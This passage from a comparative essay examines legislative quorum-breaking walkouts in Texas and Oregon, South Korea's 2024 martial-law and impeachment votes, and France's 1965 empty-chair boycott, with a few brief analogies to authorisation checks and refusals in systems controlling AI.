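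The timing partly supports the attorney general's version. Several of the thirteen had said they meant to end the first special session, and they returned on the first working day after it ended. Fines had been accumulating for two weeks without restoring a quorum. Still, the prospect of more fines and of the lawsuit may have discouraged the Democrats from staying away for the second session. The public record does not show how much each motive mattered.

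### Fines, and the penalties that followed

The House had no daily fine for breaking quorum in 2021 and did not adopt one until January 2023. The rule set the fine at $500 for each day a member missed in order to obstruct the House, plus a share of the cost of the search. In 2025 the House initially billed the absentees for 14 days. The chairman of its administration committee later removed two Sundays from the count because the House had not met on those days.

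The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that most of the absentees ended up owing $8,354 each, more than a Texas legislator's annual salary of $7,200. Of that, $6,000 was for twelve days of absence and $2,354 was for police expenses. In April 2026, the committee approved charges totaling $421,890 against 53 Democrats, with its six Republicans voting in favor and its five Democrats against.

The committee also had to work out which absences were deliberate. It reduced the fine for Salman Bhojani, who had spent half the walkout in Pakistan with a sick relative, and cancelled the fine for Claudia Ordaz, who was having fertility treatment. Democrats complained that the police records didn't connect the spending to searches for particular members, and that they had received 300 pages of these records only days before the hearing. The process took eight months, even though everyone knew the general purpose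 of the absences.

Collecting the money was also slow. Members cannot use campaign funds to pay, and the House can withhold 30 percent of their monthly office budget until they do. Even so, 17 had not paid by June 8, 2026 (Karlis, 2026, *Talarico, Hinojosa, other Texas Democrats have yet to pay fines*). Two of the 17 had become the Democratic nominees for governor and the US Senate.

The House did not wait for these fines before adding harsher penalties. The Texas House of Representatives' *H.R. No. 128*, adopted on September 3, 2025, made these changes for members who leave in order to obstruct business:

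- The daily fine rises from $500 to three times the daily expense allowance.
- Members lose a day's share of their office budget for each day they miss while the House is under a call, its formal order to round up absentees.
- After two consecutive days under a call, they lose any post as a committee chair or vice-chair until the next legislature.
- After three consecutive days, they lose two years of seniority for every day missed.

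The allowance was then $221, so the new fine was $663 a day. Under these rules, a member absent for 14 days would owe $9,282 in fines and lose 28 years of seniority, which affects things like the choice of offices and parking spaces. A majority of the House can excuse the penalties.

The Legislature passed a companion measure, House Bill 18, in the same week. It barred absent members and their party caucuses from accepting more than the $221 daily allowance in political contributions each day, and from spending campaign money on travel, food or lodging for the trip. The bill's author argued that walkouts had become profitable because Democrats raised money from them. Bob Hall, a Republican senator who voted for the bill in committee, pointed out that members plan walkouts for weeks and could still raise money during that time.

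The House voted 80 to 28 for its new penalties, with one member present but not voting. The 80 supporters alone would not have been a quorum, so a majority that wants tougher penalties has to adopt them while enough of the minority is present to make one. Once a walkout starts, the remaining members can use only the powers already in their rules.

### Abandoning an office or doing the job

Abbott asked the Supreme Court on August 5, 2025, to remove Gene Wu, the leader of the House Democrats. Paxton filed a petition against Wu, Hinojosa and eleven others three days later. Both sought a writ of quo warranto, an order that requires officials to show their legal right to hold office.

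Paxton's office relied on an old common-law principle that officials can forfeit an office by abusing it, neglecting it or refusing to perform its duties. The Democrats had refused to attend a session that the governor had lawfully called, which deprived everyone else of a working House. By leaving Texas, they had also put themselves beyond the arrest power that the court had upheld in 2021. The brief argued that legislators could use debate, procedure and votes, but had to "play the game, not overturn the board". Abbott warned that if such tactics were lawful, a small group could stall every session until it expired and potentially bankrupt the state.

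Wu's lawyers replied that he had not died, resigned or been expelled. They argued that his opposition to the petition showed he did not mean to give up his seat. He claimed to be representing his constituents more fully by stopping a bill they opposed. Armando Martinez, a Democrat who had stayed in Austin, later made the constitutional version of this argument to the committee considering the fines: "The power to compel attendance is not the power to punish dissent."

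Wu's argument holds only if a legislator's duty to constituents can include disabling the legislature, and the court had already said in 2021 that the quorum clause does not give the minority an absolute veto. But the state had to define abandonment broadly enough to cover members who announced their purpose, kept their titles and returned after fifteen days. The petitions also offered a way around the Texas constitution's requirement that two-thirds of the House consent to expelling a member, since the 88 members who backed the map would have been too few.

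Removal would also have changed the quorum, as the two resignations did during the 2021 walkout. If thirteen vacancies had lowered it in the same way, the House would have needed 92 members instead of 100. Judging by the number fined, about 97 had not joined the walkout, so they could have passed the map while the other absentees were still away. A majority that can persuade a court to vacate its opponents' seats during a dispute can therefore reach a quorum without forcing anyone to return.

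The court, whose justices are all Republicans, turned down both petitions on May 15, 2026, nine months after the Democrats returned. Blacklock began with the constitution, which lets the members present compel attendance and lets each House expel members, but gives the courts neither power. He wrote that judges should not settle disputes between the other branches when those branches can settle them themselves. The House had regained its quorum in two weeks through "the interplay of political and practical forces", so the court declined to take the case.

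The court did not rule that breaking quorum is lawful. Blacklock wrote that if political remedies failed in a future walkout, the court "might have occasion to consider" whether any judicial remedy was available, but his opinion expressly left that question undecided.

Justice James Sullivan of the Texas Supreme Court agreed with the result only because the crisis had passed too quickly for the court to establish the facts. Whether a member has abandoned an office is a question of fact, as Paxton himself had written in 2021, and the court normally reviews other judges' findings. Sullivan suggested that the court could use a jury, appoint a special master to take evidence or send the questions to a district judge. He found no settled answer on whether accused members could insist on a jury. Before 2025, litigants had asked the court only three times to use its own power to issue such a writ,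 and it had refused each time.

Sullivan nevertheless told the next group of quorum-breakers that they "had better be ready to pay us a visit", and that the justices could "throw them out" if they found that the members had abandoned their offices. He wrote only for himself, so the threat shows only what one justice would support. No Texas lawmaker has ever lost office solely for breaking quorum, according to The Texas Tribune, and no governor in the United States has persuaded a court to remove a legislator for it. The procedure Sullivan described would also be hard to complete within a 30-day session. It might punish absentees afterwards, and fear of that might deter some from leaving, but it would be unlikely to restore a quorum in time for a vote.

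### Outlasting the deadline

Absent members in Texas can block a bill by staying away until the session ends, but the governor can usually bring it back. A special session lasts at most 30 days, and he can call another as soon as it ends and put the same bill on the agenda. The senators who went to New Mexico outlasted one special session in 2003, and House Democrats did the same in 2021 and 2025. Each time the governor called another session, and the bill passed.

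To defeat the 2025 map, the Democrats would have had to stay away until it was too late to use it in the March 2026 primaries. That probably meant missing several more sessions, with fines of $500 a day, while living on a part-time salary and being away from their families and other jobs in Texas. Calling another session is much easier for a governor. Abbott's fear that a minority could always stay away until time ran out therefore looks exaggerated, since no Texas walkout this century has permanently stopped the bill it was aimed at.

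The Killer Bees won because the regular session was almost over and nobody revived the bill they opposed in a special session. The power to reset a deadline matters only if its holder cares enough to use it. An officer who can resubmit a lapsed AI command has much the same power, unless the command is useful only for a few hours or the rules limit resubmission.

Delay still gives opponents time to organize, and it can affect later lawsuits, because courts are reluctant to change election maps close to a vote. A federal judge who dissented from the ruling against the 2025 map complained that the Democrats should not benefit from a delay they had caused. The US Supreme Court let the state use the map, so they got little benefit from it.

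The walkout was more successful at attracting national news coverage, and Wu said it had turned opposition to the map into "a national movement". Other states redrew their districts afterwards, but KUT News' *Supreme Court of Texas refuses removal of Texas House Democratic leader* (2026) attributes this to the Texas map itself, which might have prompted them to do so without any walkout. Vince Perez, one of the Democrats who testified against the fines, said of the legislative result, "we came back and we lost".

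*Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave* (Downey, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Democrats won control of the Texas House for the first time in more than two decades and voters removed Abbott. Democrats did well generally that night, so the result doesn't show that the walkout won them votes. Republicans, now in the minority, may be the next to want to walk out. The House adopts new rules every two years, and some Republicans had planned to raise the penalties for walkouts again in 2027. The Democratic majority can now decide whether to keep the existing penalties, which would then apply to Republicans who leave.

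## Does punishing absence stop it? The Oregon record

In November 2022, Oregon voters added a penalty for persistent absence to the state constitution. Legislators who miss ten floor sessions without permission cannot serve the following term. The Texas House can excuse its penalties by majority vote, but Oregon's takes effect automatically. Six months after voters approved the penalty, the longest walkout in the state's history began, and ten senators reached the limit.

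### Walkouts over maps and climate bills

Oregon's two-thirds quorum lets 11 senators, or 21 of the 60 representatives, halt their chamber by staying away, and both parties have done so. In June 2001, 25 House Democrats stayed away because the Republican majority planned to adopt new electoral districts by resolution, which would not have needed the Democratic governor's signature. The plan failed, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 113, Exclusion from Re-election for Legislative Absenteeism Initiative (2022)*.

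On June 20, 2019, all eleven Republican senators walked out to block House Bill 2020, a climate bill that would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and made companies pay for their pollution. The Democrats had 18 seats, two short of a quorum. Governor Kate Brown sent the state police after the absentees, who went to Idaho and Montana. Five days into the walkout, the Senate president announced that Democrats did not have the votes to pass the bill anyway, and the Republicans returned on June 29.

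Democrats tried again in 2020 with a climate bill, Senate Bill 1530. Eleven Republican senators stopped attending on February 24, and House Republicans left too. On March 5, three days before the session had to end, the leaders of both chambers gave up. The bill died, along with most other business. OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster, counted only three bills passed in the session.

The walkouts stopped the Legislature from voting, but the policy survived because Governor Brown didn't need a vote to act. Two days after the session's deadline, she ordered the state's environmental regulator to limit emissions under powers it already had. This led to the Climate Protection Program, which The Corvallis Advocate's *Oregon's GOP lawmakers Revisit Cap-and-Invest 7 Years After They Walked Out* (2026) describes as more expensive for industry than a carbon market. Companies pay about $129 for each credit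 that offsets a ton of emissions, compared with roughly $30 in California. The state's largest gas utility is suing over the program, although it had not opposed the final version of the 2019 bill. By September 2026, Republican and Democratic lawmakers were discussing a carbon market again.

Two walkouts in 2021 were shorter. Republican senators stayed away for five days in February and March to protest the governor's pandemic policies. That September, House Republicans delayed a new congressional map for two days, and the House passed it as soon as they returned.

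### Why voters got a penalty instead of a lower quorum

Democrats could not easily punish walkouts through the Legislature, because Republicans could walk out of that debate too. When Democratic Senator Rob Wagner held a committee hearing in 2021 on bills to penalize absence, Republicans refused to attend. Three public sector unions then took a proposed constitutional amendment directly to voters.

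The most direct amendment would have lowered the quorum to a simple majority. The unions decided against it because a personal penalty polled better, according to OPB's report on the 2022 vote. Voters responded to the argument that legislators should lose their jobs if they don't come to work. The campaign had drafted ten measures with different combinations of penalties, including $500 fines for unexcused absences. Some would have changed the legislative calendar so that absentees could not block bills by waiting for the session to end. Those changes addressed the tactic more directly than penalties did, since the 2020 boycott had worked by lasting until the session was nearly over.

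The unions' final choice, Measure 113, classifies ten or more unexcused absences from floor sessions during one legislative session as disorderly behavior. It bars members who reach that number from serving in either chamber for a term. Voters approved it with 68.3 percent of the vote, 1,292,127 to 599,204. Supporters raised about $2.5 million, and Ballotpedia found no organized campaign against it.

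The measure still had critics. *The Oregonian*'s editorial board argued that constituents should decide whether to keep a legislator who had walked out, since some might approve of the walkout. Others objected that the Senate president and House speaker, who normally belong to the majority party, decide which absences to excuse. The *Portland Mercury* endorsed the measure partly because legislators could still use walkouts as a threat.

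### Six weeks in 2023

On May 3, 2023, ten of the twelve Republican senators and an independent, Brian Boquist, stayed away as votes approached on abortion, transgender health care and guns. That left 19 senators, 17 Democrats and two Republicans, one short of a quorum, so any absentee could have ended the walkout by returning. The Republican leader, Tim Knopp, said Democrats were ignoring a 1979 law requiring bill summaries that someone with an eighth-grade education could read. The Democratic leader, Kate Lieber, said the Republicans were really objecting to the bills themselves.

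Wagner, by then president of the Senate, had approved every request for an excused absence that year. Two days into the walkout, he announced that from May 6 he would approve them only in extraordinary circumstances. He also revoked excuses he had already granted for a garden show and a graduation. According to the federal appeals court decision in *Linthicum v. Wagner* (9th Cir. 2024), he enforced the policy against members of both parties. He excused Boquist for two days when a water line burst on his farm, but denied other senators' requests based on illness, family health problems and a wedding.

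A panel that removed signers for repeatedly abstaining would also need someone to judge their excuses, and during an attempted coup that person might be the one plotting it.

Three senators reached their tenth unexcused absence on May 15, according to Ballotpedia's *Three Oregon senators become ineligible for re-election under Measure 113*. They could no longer regain eligibility by returning, and the walkout continued for another month. Boquist finished with 30 unexcused absences and a Republican colleague, Dennis Linthicum, with 32. Measure 113 imposed no further penalty for the 20 or so absences after the tenth, although Democrats voted on June 1 to fine absentees $325 a day.

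The boycott ended on June 15, after 43 days, when the two parties agreed to change the bills:

- House Bill 2002 lost its funding for reproductive health care and abortion centers in rural areas and on public university campuses. Children under 14 could still have an abortion without a parent's consent, but only after a health care provider had assessed them. The provisions on transgender care stayed largely the same.
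- House Bill 2005 kept its ban on making untraceable guns without serial numbers. It lost provisions that would have raised the minimum age for buying most guns from 18 to 21 and let local governments ban guns in public places.

Republicans also secured a promise to rewrite the bill summaries. These were real gains for a party that could not have won any of the votes. The regular session could last no more than 160 days, so by June the boycott threatened every other bill still waiting in the Senate. That presumably gave Democrats a strong reason to compromise. The penalty hurt the senators who joined the boycott but did not reduce the pressure on the majority.

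### Two lawsuits over the penalty

Measure 113's ban applies "for the term following the election after the member's current term is completed." Five of the senators, including Knopp and Linthicum, argued that this gave them another term before the ban began. Oregon elects legislators in November, but their terms end the following January. If a senator's term ended in January 2025, the first election for that seat after the term ended would be in November 2028. On this reading, the senator could run in 2024 and serve four more years, and the ban would first apply to the term starting in January 2029.

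The secretary of state, who runs Oregon's elections, thought that "after the member's current term is completed" described the banned term, not the election, so the ban would start in January 2025. She acknowledged that a comma would have made her interpretation clearer.

The Oregon Supreme Court upheld the secretary of state's interpretation in *Knopp v. Griffin-Valade* on February 1, 2024. The justices accepted that the senators' version might be "the more grammatical reading", but found that the words could support either one, so they asked what voters would have understood. The title printed on every ballot said that absent legislators would be "disqualified from holding next term of office". An explanatory statement mailed to voters' households gave the same meaning. A five-member committee that included supporters and opponents of the measure had written the statement and approved it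 unanimously. The senators could not point to any ballot material or news report that supported their version.

This dispute weakens 2023 as a test of deterrence. When the walkout began, no court had ruled on when the ban would start, and some senators may have expected to keep their seats for another term.

Linthicum and Boquist also went to federal court, arguing that the First Amendment protected their walkout as a protest. On February 29, 2024, the Ninth Circuit refused to block their disqualification while the case continued. It relied on a 2011 US Supreme Court decision that a legislator's vote exercises power belonging to the people and is not the legislator's personal speech. The judges viewed quorum denial the same way, because only a senator can stop a bill by staying away. They also noted that legislatures have long had the power to force absent members to attend, which would be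 hard to explain if members had a personal right to be absent.

Oregon's constitution also lets any legislator register dissent by putting a protest, with reasons, in their chamber's official journal. Like a signed refusal, the protest records the objection, but it doesn't stop the majority from acting.

### Who took the seats

The penalty removed senators, but Republicans kept most of the seats. One exception was Knopp's seat in Bend, which Anthony Broadman, a Democrat, won in the 2024 election. Senate Democrats chose Broadman as their leader two years later, according to OPB's *Oregon Senate Democrats pick leaders as they head into long session* (2026).

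Daniel Bonham, another disqualified Republican, left the Senate before his term ended, and Christine Drazan, also a Republican, took his place. OPB's *Oregon Democrats cheer on Texas walkout while Republicans see 'hypocrisy'* (2025) reported Bonham's complaint that Oregon Democrats would "praise" the Texas Democrats for walking out but "throw us out".

Because Oregon senators serve four-year terms, three of the disqualified Republicans did not have to leave until January 2027. Willamette Week's *Democrats Bolster Supermajorities in Oregon Statehouse* (2026) reported that in the election to replace them, Republican Courtney Bangs won Suzanne Weber's seat and Democrats gained only one Senate seat, in Marion County. That seat was apparently Kim Thatcher's. Cedric Hayden's seat and Bonham's old seat, which Drazan had given up to run for governor, therefore stayed Republican.

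Until they left office, Weber, Thatcher and Hayden kept all their powers, including the power to help deny a quorum, which they used again in February 2026.

### One blocked Senate session in 2026

Democrats had raised gas taxes and vehicle fees in 2025, and a Republican-led petition forced a referendum on the increases. The vote was due in November 2026, when many of the Democrats who had supported the increases would be on the same ballot. Senate Bill 1599 would move the referendum to the May primary. Election officials wanted the bill signed by February 25 so they had time to prepare, which gave opponents reason to think a short delay might stop the move.

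On February 18, none of the 12 Republican senators came to the afternoon floor session, and the 18 Democrats could not make a quorum. No Republican received an unexcused absence, because they had all attended an earlier floor session that day (VanderHart, 2026, *Republicans are a no-show in Oregon Senate as contentious bill vote nears*). Their leader, Bruce Starr, stayed in the Capitol and called the boycott a "pause button". He declined to say whether Republicans were considering staying away for nine days, the most they could miss without penalty.

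The Republicans returned the next morning. VanderHart (2026), in *Republicans return to Oregon Senate after Wednesday no-show*, found no obvious concession except that Democrats had postponed the vote until Friday. By Friday, one Democratic senator was absent, another opposed the bill and a third had doubts. The Senate passed the bill on Monday, February 23, by 17 votes to 13.

House Republicans walked out that same day. Their leader said they were protesting the handling of a complaint about a Democratic representative, but *House Republicans boycott Oregon Legislature over workplace complaint, gas tax vote* (Dake and Dole, 2026) quoted others who also wanted to stop the referendum bill. The boycott and the Democrats' disagreements together delayed the bill past February 25.

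That date mattered less than it had seemed to. A spokeswoman for the secretary of state had already said that it was "not a hard and fast rule or law" and that March 8 might still be possible (VanderHart, *Oregon Senate passes bill to move gas tax vote to May*, 2026). The House passed the bill 31 to 20 on March 2. Eight Republicans had walked out, far too few to break the quorum, and Elkhorn Media Group's *House passes moving gas tax vote to May* (2026) reported that all eight received unexcused absences. Opponents sued, but the referendum went ahead on May 19. More than 83 percent of the votes in the early count were against the tax increases (OPB, 2026).

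Republicans achieved more on a gun control bill, winning amendments that removed its significant changes to gun permits and left only a delay in an existing law until 2028. The Corvallis Advocate's *After Walkouts, Budget Woes, and Trump Tensions* (2026) reports Starr's account that too few Republicans would have attended for the Senate to do business if Democrats had scheduled the bill without promising to amend it. Legislators can win concessions by threatening to walk out, without being absent.

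The Legislature adjourned on March 6, and there is no sign of another walkout by early December. The quorum is still two-thirds, despite a proposal to lower it to a majority.

### Has the penalty shortened boycotts?

| Walkout | Who stayed away | How long | What they opposed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 11 senators | 9 days | Climate bill | Died |
| February to March 2020 | 11 senators and House Republicans | About two weeks | Climate bill | Died, but the governor ordered similar measures |
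| February to March 2021 | 11 senators | 5 days | Pandemic policies | Absentees returned after publicizing their demands |
| September 2021 | House Republicans | 2 days | New congressional map | Passed |
| *Measure 113 takes effect* | | | | |
| May to June 2023 | 11 senators | 43 days | Abortion, transgender care and gun bills | Passed with changes |
| February 2026 | 12 senators, then House Republicans | One Senate session, at least one day in the House | Earlier referendum on transport taxes | Passed after a delay |

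The Senate boycott of 2026 was the shortest on this list, and Starr's refusal to rule out nine days suggests that people were thinking about the limit. A senator who hopes to run again has a reason to return before the tenth absence. But the two walkouts of 2021 were also short, and legislators could not lose their eligibility for joining them.

Nine absences can be enough to kill a bill. The 2019 walkout lasted nine days, and in 2020 the chambers' leaders gave up on the ninth weekday. These two walkouts prompted Measure 113, yet both might have stayed within its limit, depending on how many floor sessions the leaders called. Leaders can make absent members reach the limit sooner by holding floor sessions more often. In 2023, the first senators reached ten absences on the thirteenth day.

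Some legislators also have little to lose. Ed Diehl, a Republican representative running for governor in 2026, told OPB during the House boycott, "I have no intention of returning." He had already given up his chance of re-election to the House, and Measure 113 would not keep him from becoming governor because it bars people only from the Legislature. Weber, Thatcher and Hayden could not run for their Senate seats again even if they attended. These three and Drazan, who was also running for governor, made up a third of Senate Republicans.

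The size of the majority may now matter more than the penalty. From January 2027, Democrats will have 19 senators and 39 representatives, one short of a quorum in each chamber. Blocking a quorum still takes 11 absences in the Senate and 21 in the House, but that will now be every Republican in each chamber. One Republican who wants to protect a career or disagrees with the boycott could end it by attending. Similarly, House business stalled on February 18, 2026, until four Republicans came in and made a quorum, according to Banks Post's *Oregon Republicans walk out of Senate ahead of vote on transportation referendum* (2026). But the 2023 walkout also could not lose a single participant, and it lasted six weeks.

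Legislators have denied a quorum in only two sessions since Measure 113 took effect. The first boycott, the longest in Oregon's history, came before the courts had settled when the penalty applies. The 2026 boycott came after those rulings and was very short, but it took place in a five-week session where opponents hoped that a few days' delay would be enough. The penalty may well have discouraged a longer boycott in 2026, but the two sessions were too different to tell how much of the change it caused.

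## Has denying a quorum restrained abuse of power or protected it?

Boycotts in Texas and Oregon usually preserved existing law, which both parties had lived with for years. In South Korea on the night of December 3, 2024, the default if parliament did not act was martial law, and the police and soldiers keeping lawmakers out were acting for the president. If denying a quorum simply protects the default, its value depends on whether that default is lawful and whether people can tolerate it. South Korea tests this idea well because, within eleven days, absence helped the president and withheld cooperation helped his opponents.

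### 151 votes to end martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:27 p.m. His People Power Party held 108 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly, and the opposition had used its 192 seats to reject his bills and cut his budget. Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of all members demands it, which takes 151 yes votes. This threshold, which news reports often called a quorum, was an approval quorum, unlike the participation quorum in Texas.

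About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances, according to ICONnect, a constitutional law blog, and some lawmakers climbed over the walls while others never got in. The Constitutional Court's later ruling, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), describes soldiers arriving by helicopter and breaking windows to enter the main building. Even so, 190 members reached the chamber and voted at 1:02 a.m. to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

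If soldiers had removed 40 of the 190, the motion would have fallen one vote short. Absences from Yoon's own party had already made the motion easier to block. According to The Korea Herald's *Daegu mayor, ex-PPP leader Choo Kyung-ho acquitted of obstructing martial law vote* (2026), 90 of the party's 108 members missed the vote. Prosecutors accused the party's floor leader, Choo Kyung-ho, of moving an emergency party meeting three times to keep members away, and asked for a 20-year sentence. A court acquitted him in November 2026, finding too little evidence that Yoon had asked him to block the vote or that he had agreed.

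About 20 members from outside the governing party were also missing. The attendance figures don't distinguish lawmakers who chose to stay away from those the police turned back.

### The order to remove lawmakers

Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun commanded the army's special forces that night. The Korea Times (2025) reported his testimony that Yoon had told him in a secret phone call to "drag out the people inside". He repeated this at Yoon's criminal trial. *Kwak Jonggeun Testifies in Yoon's Insurrection Trial* (Asia Business Daily) reports him saying that he remembers the call clearly because Yoon was watching the television news and remarked that the quorum did not seem to have been reached.

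One of Kwak's unit commanders testified that Kwak had told him to stop 150 or more "people" from gathering. He said he did not know at the time what the number meant or whether the people were lawmakers, according to The Edge Malaysia's *South Korea's impeached prime minister says cabinet expressed concerns over martial law*. His troops could not get into the chamber.

Kwak faced criminal charges himself, which gave him a reason to blame the president. The former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, said his own order had concerned *yowon*, or commandos, which sounds much like the Korean word for lawmakers. Yoon denied ordering anyone to pull lawmakers out. He also argued that lawmakers could have met elsewhere later to overturn the decree, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *South Korea’s impeached leader defends martial law bid during public appearance*.

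The Constitutional Court's eight justices did not believe Yoon. They found unanimously that he had told the army to break down the doors because too few members had arrived for a vote, and they removed him from office on April 4, 2025. In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the judges based the conviction on his sending the army to stop the Assembly from working, and refused to treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection in itself. Yoon has appealed, and *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) gives January 26, 2027, as the date for the verdict.

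A government that controls the police can therefore keep lawmakers away by force. Soldiers can't easily make a lawmaker vote no, but they can carry one out of the room, and under an approval quorum the effect is the same. If the rule had counted only the votes cast, removing 40 members would not have blocked the motion, since the other 150 could have passed it unopposed. But that rule would also let a handful of loyalists meet behind a police cordon and approve whatever the president wanted. A penalty for absence like Oregon's would not have helped either, because it would have punished lawmakers stuck outside the gates unless someone excused them.

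The Constitutional Court found that the prime minister and the responsible ministers had not countersigned the martial law declaration, as required. Yoon announced it anyway, and the army acted on it. He is now serving a separate seven-year sentence for several offences, including preparing a martial law document after the event. A missing signature stops an order only if the people or machines carrying it out check for signatures, which is one attraction of building the check into the software that controls AI systems.

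### Officers who refused or stalled

The Constitutional Court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to public resistance and to the "passive execution of duties" by soldiers and police. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, describes what several of them did:

- Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval the helicopters needed to cross Seoul's airspace, refused three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. This delayed them by 40 minutes.
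- Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, the legal director of the army's 1st Corps, reported that an order to set up a joint command room with the police was illegal. The 1st Corps sent no troops, although other corps did.
- Colonel Yoon Bi-na and all six of her colleagues in a military intelligence command's legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers.
- Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the National Intelligence Service, did not act on a phone call in which the president told him to help with arrests.

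None of them could have stopped martial law alone. Although Ryu's advice held back one corps, soldiers still entered the election commission, took the phones of the staff on duty and recorded its computer systems. But the plan needed many people to act promptly, so each refusal or delay gave lawmakers more time. According to Won, the 40 minutes let enough lawmakers reach the chamber. This fits Kwak's testimony that Yoon complained about the missing quorum when soldiers were already at the Assembly.

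Withholding cooperation protected the constitution here because the orders were unlawful. The same officers could have stalled a lawful order to evacuate a town just as easily.

Much of the resistance was ambiguous, and this has hurt Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who led a security group in the capital's defence command. He told his troops to wait at the northern end of Seogang Bridge instead of crossing to the island where the Assembly stands. He testified that his commander had ordered him to support other troops from outside as they dragged lawmakers out. He chose not to pass the order on. Asia News Network's *Court adds extra hearing to impeached South Korean President Yoon’s trial* reports that he was then the only witness the justices had called themselves.

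One special prosecutor judged that Cho had responded passively or refused, and did not charge him. A second team indicted him in August 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that the team did so because Cho had told troops to bring batons and head for the Assembly, and did not withdraw them at once when he heard the order to remove lawmakers. His lawyers reply that he believed he was in an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and stopped at the bridge to avoid a confrontation. His trial opened in November.

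A signed refusal might have spared Cho much of this dispute, though his superiors could then have replaced him that night.

The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, carried out some orders but not others. By Won's account, he did not cooperate with orders to arrest lawmakers, but he did send police to the Assembly. The court that convicted Yoon sentenced Cho to 12 years in prison, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*.

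### Walking out of a secret ballot

Four days after the declaration, on December 7, the Assembly took up a motion to impeach Yoon. Impeaching a president takes two-thirds of all members, or 200 yes votes, so the 192 opposition members needed eight votes from the governing party. Nearly all of that party's members left the chamber. The Diplomat's *PPP Neutralizes Vote to Impeach South Korea’s President* (2024) reports that only 195 members cast ballots. That was too few to reach 200 yes votes, so officials scrapped the motion without counting the ballots, as The Korea Times (2024) explained. If all the opposition members voted, only three members of the governing party did.

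The party could have defeated the motion without leaving, because 101 no votes would have been enough and it had 108 members. Shortly before the walkout, its members had stayed for a vote on overriding Yoon's veto of a bill to investigate his wife. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members present. If all 108 had left, the other 192 would have needed only 128 votes to pass the bill. By staying, the party kept the requirement at 200, and the bill failed with 198.

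| Vote | Yes votes required | Result | Effect of leaving the chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 4, end martial law | Majority of all members (151) | 190 in favour, passed | Same as voting no |
| December 7, override the veto | Two-thirds of members present (200 of 300) | 198 in favour, failed | Makes the bill easier to pass |
| December 7, impeach Yoon | Two-thirds of all members (200) | 195 ballots, not counted | Same as voting no |
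| December 14, impeach Yoon | Two-thirds of all members (200) | 204 to 85, passed | Same as voting no |

The vote on the vetoed bill was secret, and 198 members voted for the bill, six more than the opposition had. At least six members of the governing party must have supported it, but their leaders could not tell which. The impeachment vote was also secret, so if everyone had stayed for it, eight governing-party members could have joined the opposition to impeach Yoon without anyone being able to prove who they were.

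The walkout took away that protection. A member who wanted to vote for impeachment had to stay in the chamber or return to it in view of the party. Asia Business Daily reported that only one of the party's members, Ahn Cheol-soo, stayed while the opposition's floor leader shouted for the others to return. The leaders may have had other motives, such as denying the public a count. But the walkout let them see who complied, and an instruction to vote no could not have done that.

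A week later the party's members took part, and the Assembly impeached Yoon by 204 votes to 85. CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea’s Impeachment* counts 12 of the party's members among the 204. Mass protests had put pressure on lawmakers in the meantime, so the return to a secret ballot can't fully explain the result. Yoon lost his powers at once, and the Constitutional Court, which had vacancies and its own quorum problem, took up the case.

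Yoon's lawyers argued that the Assembly could not vote on impeachment again after the first attempt. A motion that the Assembly has rejected cannot return in the same session, but the opposition had introduced the second motion in a new session, and the justices accepted it as valid. One justice suggested a law to limit how many times lawmakers may try to impeach. Without such a limit, boycotting an impeachment vote may only delay impeachment, much as walkouts delayed new district maps in Texas.

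There is a case for letting a third of a parliament protect an elected president from a hostile majority. The Constitutional Court noted that the Assembly had introduced 22 impeachment motions against officials under Yoon, which raised concerns that the opposition was using impeachment as a political weapon. It was also lawful for Yoon to stay in office after the December 7 boycott, since a president does so until parliament impeaches him. But the boycott left the armed forces under the command of a man who had just sent soldiers into parliament. He did not declare martial law again that week, but the boycotters could not have guaranteed that he wouldn't.

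The two parties then fought over the threshold. In late December the Assembly impeached Han Duck-soo, the prime minister who was standing in for Yoon. The governing party said that impeaching an acting president should require 200 votes, as it does for a president. The Speaker applied the 151-vote rule for ministers, under which a boycott by 108 members could not block the impeachment. The party's lawmakers did not vote, and they later complained that the Speaker had infringed their right to take part. Asia Business Daily reported that the Constitutional Court dismissed the complaint by six to two. The court had already restored Han to office in a separate case.

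### France's empty chair

France used a boycott in 1965 to protect a veto it was about to lose. Ministers from the six countries of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, made its main decisions in a Council, and many of those decisions needed unanimity. Under the Treaty of Rome, the Community's founding treaty, several important decisions would move to weighted majority voting in January 1966.

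The immediate dispute was over how to fund farm subsidies. The Commission, the Community's executive, wanted a method that would give the Community its own revenue and the European Parliament more say over the budget. President Charles de Gaulle objected to both changes. When talks collapsed at the end of June, France stopped sending ministers to the Council, and the boycott became known as the empty chair crisis.

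Where the treaty required unanimity, a government could block a decision by staying away, but not by attending and abstaining. France could have attended and voted no on these decisions, but its absence blocked them all at once. It also put pressure on the other five countries over majority voting, where France's formal position was much weaker. A weighted majority needed 12 of 17 votes, and France had four, so the others could reach 12 without it. They continued to meet, but they did not want to build a common market without one of its largest members.

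The boycott hurt France too. Its farmers stood to gain from the subsidies, their main union turned against de Gaulle, and in December he needed a second round to win re-election. France returned in January 1966, after seven months.

In the settlement, known as the Luxembourg compromise, all six governments promised to look for solutions that everyone could accept when a country's very important interests were at stake. France added that discussion must then continue until they agreed unanimously, and the six noted that they differed over what should happen if they never did. Although the treaty's voting rules did not change, governments avoided outvoting one another for most of the next two decades. The informal veto had limits. In 1982 other governments outvoted Britain on farm prices even though it had claimed a very important interest, and from 1987 a new treaty brought more decisions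 under majority voting.

De Gaulle's supporters could say that he had stopped an unelected Commission from taking power that belonged to national governments. His critics could answer that France had agreed to majority voting by treaty and then blocked it. Either way, the deadlock was tolerable because the existing common market kept working and the dispute was mainly about how fast it would grow.

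### Lebanon's missing presidents

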